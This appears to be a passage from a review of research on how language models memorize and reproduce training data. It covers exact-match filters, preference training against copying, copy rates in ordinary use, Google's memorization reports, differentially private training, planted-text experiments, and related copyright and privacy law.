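Lee describes the overall finding as a "recency bias". This suggests that text near the end of a long training run is most at risk, and that developers could concentrate privacy protections there. However, a failed attack does not prove that the information is gone, because a better attack might still find it. The later Hubble project, which planted text in larger language models, also studied the effect of training order.

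### Copying with small changes

In October 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocks verbatim copying almost perfectly, then showed why blocking it isn't enough. Ippolito came up with the idea for the filter, worked on the code, and ran the paper's experiments with GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

The method, MemFree decoding, checks each token before adding it to the generated text. If the token and the nine before it form a 10-gram from the training data, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model uses its next choice.

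Searching the whole Pile at every step would be far too slow, so the program uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which 10-grams it has stored. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Seven hash functions each assign a 10-gram to one position in the row, and storing the 10-gram sets those seven bits to 1. To look one up, the program checks whether all seven of its bits are 1. The answer is always yes for a stored 10-gram, and occasionally yes by chance for one that isn't stored. The number of bits needed per 10-gram depends only on the accepted rate of false alarms, f:

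bits per 10-gram = −ln f / (ln 2)²

A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1 percent needs about 9.6 bits for each 10-gram it stores. The filter for the 800-gigabyte Pile took up 1.6 gigabytes because it left out 10-grams that occurred fewer than ten times. Including all of them would have required 40.5 gigabytes.

The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 of the test passages exactly without the filter, and only four with it. Those four were too rare to be in the filter. But many outputs were still obvious copies. For example, if the filter blocks the tenth token of a memorized passage and the model writes "&" instead of "and", each of the next nine tokens completes a 10-gram that includes the "&", and that 10-gram probably isn't in the filter. The model can go back to copying until the next token would be the tenth copied in a row, when the filter forces another small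 change. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes, often to spelling, punctuation or spacing. Exact-match filters in deployed products also let near-copies through.

The filter can also block legitimate text. Ippolito and colleagues checked reference answers for standard language tasks and found that 88.6 percent of the summaries of US bills contained at least one stored 10-gram, in some cases part of the name of a law. The filter would have prevented a model from producing those summaries word for word.

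To count near-copies, the researchers treated an output as approximately memorized if its BLEU score against the true continuation was above 0.75. In one example just over the threshold, the model reproduced a passage about the Greek origin of the word "nostalgia" with slight changes to wording and punctuation. Under this definition, models without the filter had memorized up to twice as much as under the exact test.

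The paper is not entirely consistent about how far to trust that figure. In the main text, the researchers warn that the threshold may count both too much and too little, and that people might not recognize every case as copying. In an appendix, they more confidently describe every example they inspected above 0.75 as unambiguous memorization, and the resulting figure as a reliable lower bound. They acknowledge in both places that the measure misses some copies, and a thorough paraphrase would certainly score low. The case against exact matching doesn't depend on the threshold, since the filtered outputs include passages that any reader would recognize as copied.

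### Training a model not to copy

A filter leaves the model itself unchanged. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, instead trained models to prefer a paraphrase to the original text. They prompted a model with the openings of a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages it continued most closely. A larger model then paraphrased each one. Training used direct preference optimization, a standard method for teaching a model to favour one text over another. For an original x and its paraphrase y, the loss is:

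loss = −log σ( β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log[π(x) / π₀(x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability before this training, β is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After ParaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Web passages closely reproduced | 33.4% | 21.6% |
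| Book passages closely reproduced | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| 11-grams in creative writing found in the Pile | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Famous texts quoted correctly on request | 26.5% | 1.5% |

The training data contained none of the book passages in the test, so the model had learned something general about avoiding memorized text. Methods that made it directly unlearn the books nearly eliminated book copying but hardly affected creative writing. Training on random passages instead of memorized ones reduced book copying only to 12.6 percent.

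The web and book tests allow for small edits, because they count a passage as reproduced if more than half of it appears in the output in the right order. The creative writing test counts only exact runs, so it can miss near-copies, as MemFree does. Overlap in runs of five hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the model departs from a memorized passage only after copying a good part of it. Some of the measured improvement in creative writing may therefore come from near-copies replacing exact ones.

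The last row of the table shows a serious drawback, since users sometimes want an exact quotation. To avoid it, the researchers trained another model, Tulu 3 8B, with an instruction that either allowed or forbade copying, and mixed in ordinary training examples. With copying allowed, the model quoted famous texts almost as well as before (27.5 percent, compared with 28.0). When told not to copy, it reproduced 7.6 percent of web passages, down from 19.9, but its score on one test of following instructions also fell, from 32.8 to 23.9.

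The researchers did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models generally memorize more. The memorized text also remains in the model, so anyone who controls the instruction can make the model copy it again.

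## 2023 to 2026: chatbots, planted text and copyright

The studies up to 2022 mostly gave a model the opening of a training passage and checked whether it produced the rest, but few people use a chatbot that way. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Ippolito and others reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that an attacker could recover training text from a deployed chatbot. This did not establish how much copied text chatbots produce for people who only want help with a letter or a tutorial.

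### Copying in ordinary use

For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando, Ippolito and three colleagues gave 3,696 everyday requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The requests covered 15 creative, explanatory and argumentative writing tasks. The researchers wrote some themselves, such as "Write a travel blog post about Rwanda", and took 2,000 from Reddit forums where people ask for stories or simple explanations.

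The companies do not publish their training data, so the team searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 instead. They looked for strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in both the output and the web text, and allowed for anything the model could have copied from the request.

overlap rate = (characters in matching strings) / (all characters in the output)

Average overlap ranged from about 7 percent for Gemini 1.5 to more than 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27 percent. The team found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with older models.

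Long copies were much rarer. About 2.5 percent of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. In one of these, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Most of the longest matches included code, although none of the requests were explicitly for code.

Fifty characters is about eight words, so some matches are coincidences. One was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anybody might write. Aerni and colleagues therefore ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training data ended. The median human text had no overlap. Human stories and explanations also had less overlap on average than the models' did. For film reviews, the human average was over 7 percent, largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with at least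 80 percent overlap, 122 contained text copied from other reviews.

The researchers also asked each model for news articles about real events from before and after its training cutoff. Overlap was almost twice as high for events before the cutoff, which suggests that memorization accounts for a good part of the overlap.

On average, instructing the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the overlap rate from about 16 to 6 percent for the Llama models and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But the models still occasionally copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

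### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ordinary prompts with training prefixes. They used three models whose training data is public, so they could search the data. The models were Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text; and OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters. All three were base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

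| Prompt | Outputs sharing 50 or more consecutive tokens with the training data |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

Barmina and colleagues combine two such figures into a propensity score. If p is the rate under ordinary conditions and c is the rate with training prefixes, then:

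propensity = p / (p + c)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. The two kinds of sentence scored between 0.04 and 0.22. OLMo 3 scored 0.82 without a prompt, because 41.4 percent of its outputs contained a long match, compared with about 9 percent when it started from a training prefix.

Most of the unprompted matches were boilerplate. Of 100 that the researchers inspected from OLMo 3, 72 were coding exercises or other code. But repetition doesn't explain all the matches. When the researchers counted only passages that occur once in the training data, Comma still produced a long match in 6.6 percent of unprompted outputs and 5.1 percent of prefixed ones.

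These results show that the prefix test, contrary to a common reading, does not give an upper bound on how often a model produces copied text. A model that writes the same software licence over and over produces a lot of memorized text while revealing very little of its training data. The test may still give a loose upper bound on how much training data an attacker could recover, which is how the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes it, with actual attacks providing a loose lower bound.

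The 50-token threshold also matters because models are more likely to reproduce shorter passages by chance. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced 0.74 percent of 50-token passages from its training data and 0.04 percent of those outside it. With 10-token passages, it reproduced text outside the training data about a quarter as often as text from it. The 50-character strings that Aerni and colleagues counted are roughly 12 to 17 tokens long, so chance probably inflates their averages, but it can't explain the copies of 1,000 characters.

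Neither study shows how often current chatbots copy from their training data. Aerni and colleagues tested chatbots from 2024 but had no access to their training data. Barmina and colleagues had the training data for the models they tested, but none of those models were chatbots. Training a model to be a chatbot could make it more or less likely to copy.

### What Google measures

Google has published memorization rates for its models since its 2022 report on PaLM, which lists Ippolito among its many authors. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma models, which Google released openly, uses the same test as the report on PaLM 2. The developers took 10,000 documents from each source in the training data, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each document, and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original text.

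Google counts exact matches as exact memorization. Following the 2022 filter paper by Ippolito and colleagues, it also counts approximate memorization, which it defines as an edit distance of up to 10 percent, or about five changes in 50 tokens. The 2022 paper used BLEU instead.

Memorization rates have fallen in Google's recent models. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports rates below 0.1 percent, with more memorization of code, wiki pages and scientific text than of other sources. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a further drop. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) draws on more than 700,000 documents and describes the same trend in Google's larger commercial models.

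Near-copies now make up most of the memorization that remains. Counting them raised the measured total for the first Gemma model by about half. In Gemma 3, approximate memorization was on average about 24 times as common as exact memorization, so a test for exact matches would miss nearly all the memorized text. This strongly supports the argument Ippolito and colleagues made in 2022.

Google's reports don't explain the shift, but *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) shows one way it can happen. An intervention inside Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, cut exact reproduction from 46.1 to 8.9 percent of test passages. The share reproduced only approximately fell much less, from 42.2 to 34.1 percent. At a weaker setting, exact reproduction also fell, but paraphrases became more common.

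Google also ran the memorized outputs of Gemma 3 and the Gemini 2 models through a tool that detects personal information, and found none. The tool tends to flag too much, which makes the result more convincing. But Google checked only outputs that had already matched a training passage for 50 tokens, so the test would miss a phone number that a model reproduced correctly if the surrounding text was wrong.

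Outsiders can't tell whether the decline has continued. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorization rate and mentions only that the developers filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation".

### Differential privacy in a larger model

All these measurements describe how a model behaved on a sample of text. Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead, but in 2022 Carlini and colleagues observed that developers rarely used it. Google later trained a 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start, on the 13 trillion tokens it had used for Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open model trained this way. Chiyuan Zhang, the first author of the counterfactual memorization paper, was one of its technical leads.

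At each training step, the program limits how far any one sequence of 1,024 tokens can move the parameters, then adds random noise. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one sequence, and S is any set of possible trained models. The guarantee is:

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ is about one in ten billion. Including a sequence can therefore make any outcome at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, apart from the allowance δ.

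Google tested VaultGemma with about a million training samples and detected no exact or approximate memorization. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

The guarantee is weaker for repeated text, such as the text on Peter W.'s six web pages. With k copies, the exponent grows to kε, so for six copies the factor would be e¹², or about 163,000, which rules out almost nothing. Google's sampling could also include one document up to seven times. The test result suggests that VaultGemma does better in practice than this worst case, but the training data still needs to be deduplicated.

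Private training still makes models much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for the largest GPT-2. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method, so privacy does not account for its whole lead over VaultGemma. VaultGemma's developers describe it as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

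*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) looks at factual accuracy in longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 percent, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1 percent for GPT-2. Such a loss is to be expected because a model that can learn little from any one sequence will struggle with facts that appear in only a few sequences.

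VaultGemma only partly changes the situation in 2022. Developers can now apply differential privacy to an entire large training set, but they have shown this only with a small model, and users would notice the loss in quality.

### Planting text to test causes

Most evidence on how repetition affects memorization comes from text that happened to be repeated in the training data, and such text differs from other text in many ways. A researcher who only observes a finished model can't easily tell whether it memorized a sentence because the sentence was common or because it was simple.

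Researchers can isolate the effect of repetition by planting text in the training data. If they choose at random which passages to insert and how often, the groups of passages differ on average only in the number of copies. They can leave out some of the passages they prepared to measure how well the model predicts such text without having trained on it.

In 2025 John Kirchenbauer, Ippolito and others published *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*. The dataset's facts are made up, so a model that answers questions about them better than chance must have learned them from the planted text.

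The largest experiment of this type is *Hubble*, by another group (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions in this text, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each, and removed 7,540 documents that already contained matching text. The planted text made up 0.08 percent of the smaller training set. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models without the planted text.

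With the same number of copies of a text, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less in nearly every test than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger training set, but a developer who enlarges a training set by collecting more of the web may also collect more copies of the same phone number.

Memorization also depended on when the text appeared in training. The final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized text that the researchers planted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they planted text only in the last quarter than when they spread the same text throughout. These results add to the evidence on forgetting in language models, which was weak in the 2022 work by Jagielski and colleagues.

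Wei and colleagues therefore also recommend placing sensitive text early. Developers have to know which text is sensitive to do this, and they could often delete it instead. The advice is more useful for whole categories of material that developers want to keep, such as books or news.

How accurately an attacker could extract details from the biographies depended on what they already knew. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, someone who had the rest of the text could extract a missing detail with close to 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for someone who had only the person's name.

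Wei and colleagues could still recover the details from models trained on different paraphrases of each biography. When there were many copies of each biography, the larger of these models recalled details better from a name alone than the model trained on identical copies did. Varied wording seems to help a model store a fact in a form it can use in new contexts. A search for repeated strings would not find these paraphrases.

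### Copyright and privacy law

US copyright law generally protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so verbatim copying matters legally in a way that learning facts does not. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether training on copyrighted works is fair use in the United States. They favoured decisions that consider how much a model memorizes over a single answer for all models.

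That would require courts to choose a measure of memorization. When Wikipedia passages were planted four times, the larger Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted them significantly better than it would have without training on them. A test of exact reproduction showed no difference until passages were planted 16 times. Expert witnesses using different measures could therefore disagree about whether the same model had memorized a work.

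How often copying happens is also disputed. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles. OpenAI argued that such "regurgitation" is rare and that people who deliberately extract text are breaking its rules. Aerni and colleagues found that ordinary requests can produce copies too. Copies of 1,000 characters were rare, at about one output in 10,000, but at that rate a million outputs would contain about a hundred.

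In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a February 2026 brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, Stout argues that memorization is rare and that regulators should not treat models as stores of personal records. He writes that a model's parameters represent probabilities and that most of its statements about people are reconstructions or guesses. He also argues that the parameters alone do not violate US privacy law, because it mainly penalizes disclosing or misusing personal information.

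Google takes a similar position in a footnote to both the Gemma 3 and VaultGemma reports. Google says it uses "memorized" to mean that a model can sometimes generate its training data, not that the model contains a copy of that data.

The measurements support part of Stout's case, since copying is concentrated in repeated text and newer Google models do less of it. He puts the rate for recent models at 1 to 4 percent, citing the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 reports. The text of the Gemma 3 report doesn't give that figure, and Gemma 2's rate was already below 0.1 percent, so he probably overstates the rate for Google's models.

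Stout puts the success rate of the GPT-2 attack at about 0.1 percent, but that figure counts every sample the researchers never checked as free of memorized text. He also writes that random prompting produces little or no verbatim text. Barmina and colleagues, however, found long matches in up to 41.4 percent of outputs with no prompt, although mostly of boilerplate and only in base models.

He also counts phone numbers and addresses as predictable text that is easy to reproduce. Only their format is predictable, so a model that gets the digits of a particular person's number right has probably memorized them.

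A low average rate is also weak evidence about any one person's risk. Stout argues that people with a large online presence are most at risk, and the Hubble results support the idea that repetition matters. But 16 copies of a biography were enough for the larger model to fill in missing details almost perfectly when given the rest of the text, a task close to looking up a record. Larger training sets weaken this effect, and many commercial models train on far more than 100 billion tokens.

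Stout's legal argument is also limited to US privacy law. It does not cover copyright, where reproducing a passage can matter even if the passage contains nothing personal. It also does not cover the European Union, where people have a right to have their personal data erased, so it matters whether a model still holds someone's details even if it has never disclosed them.
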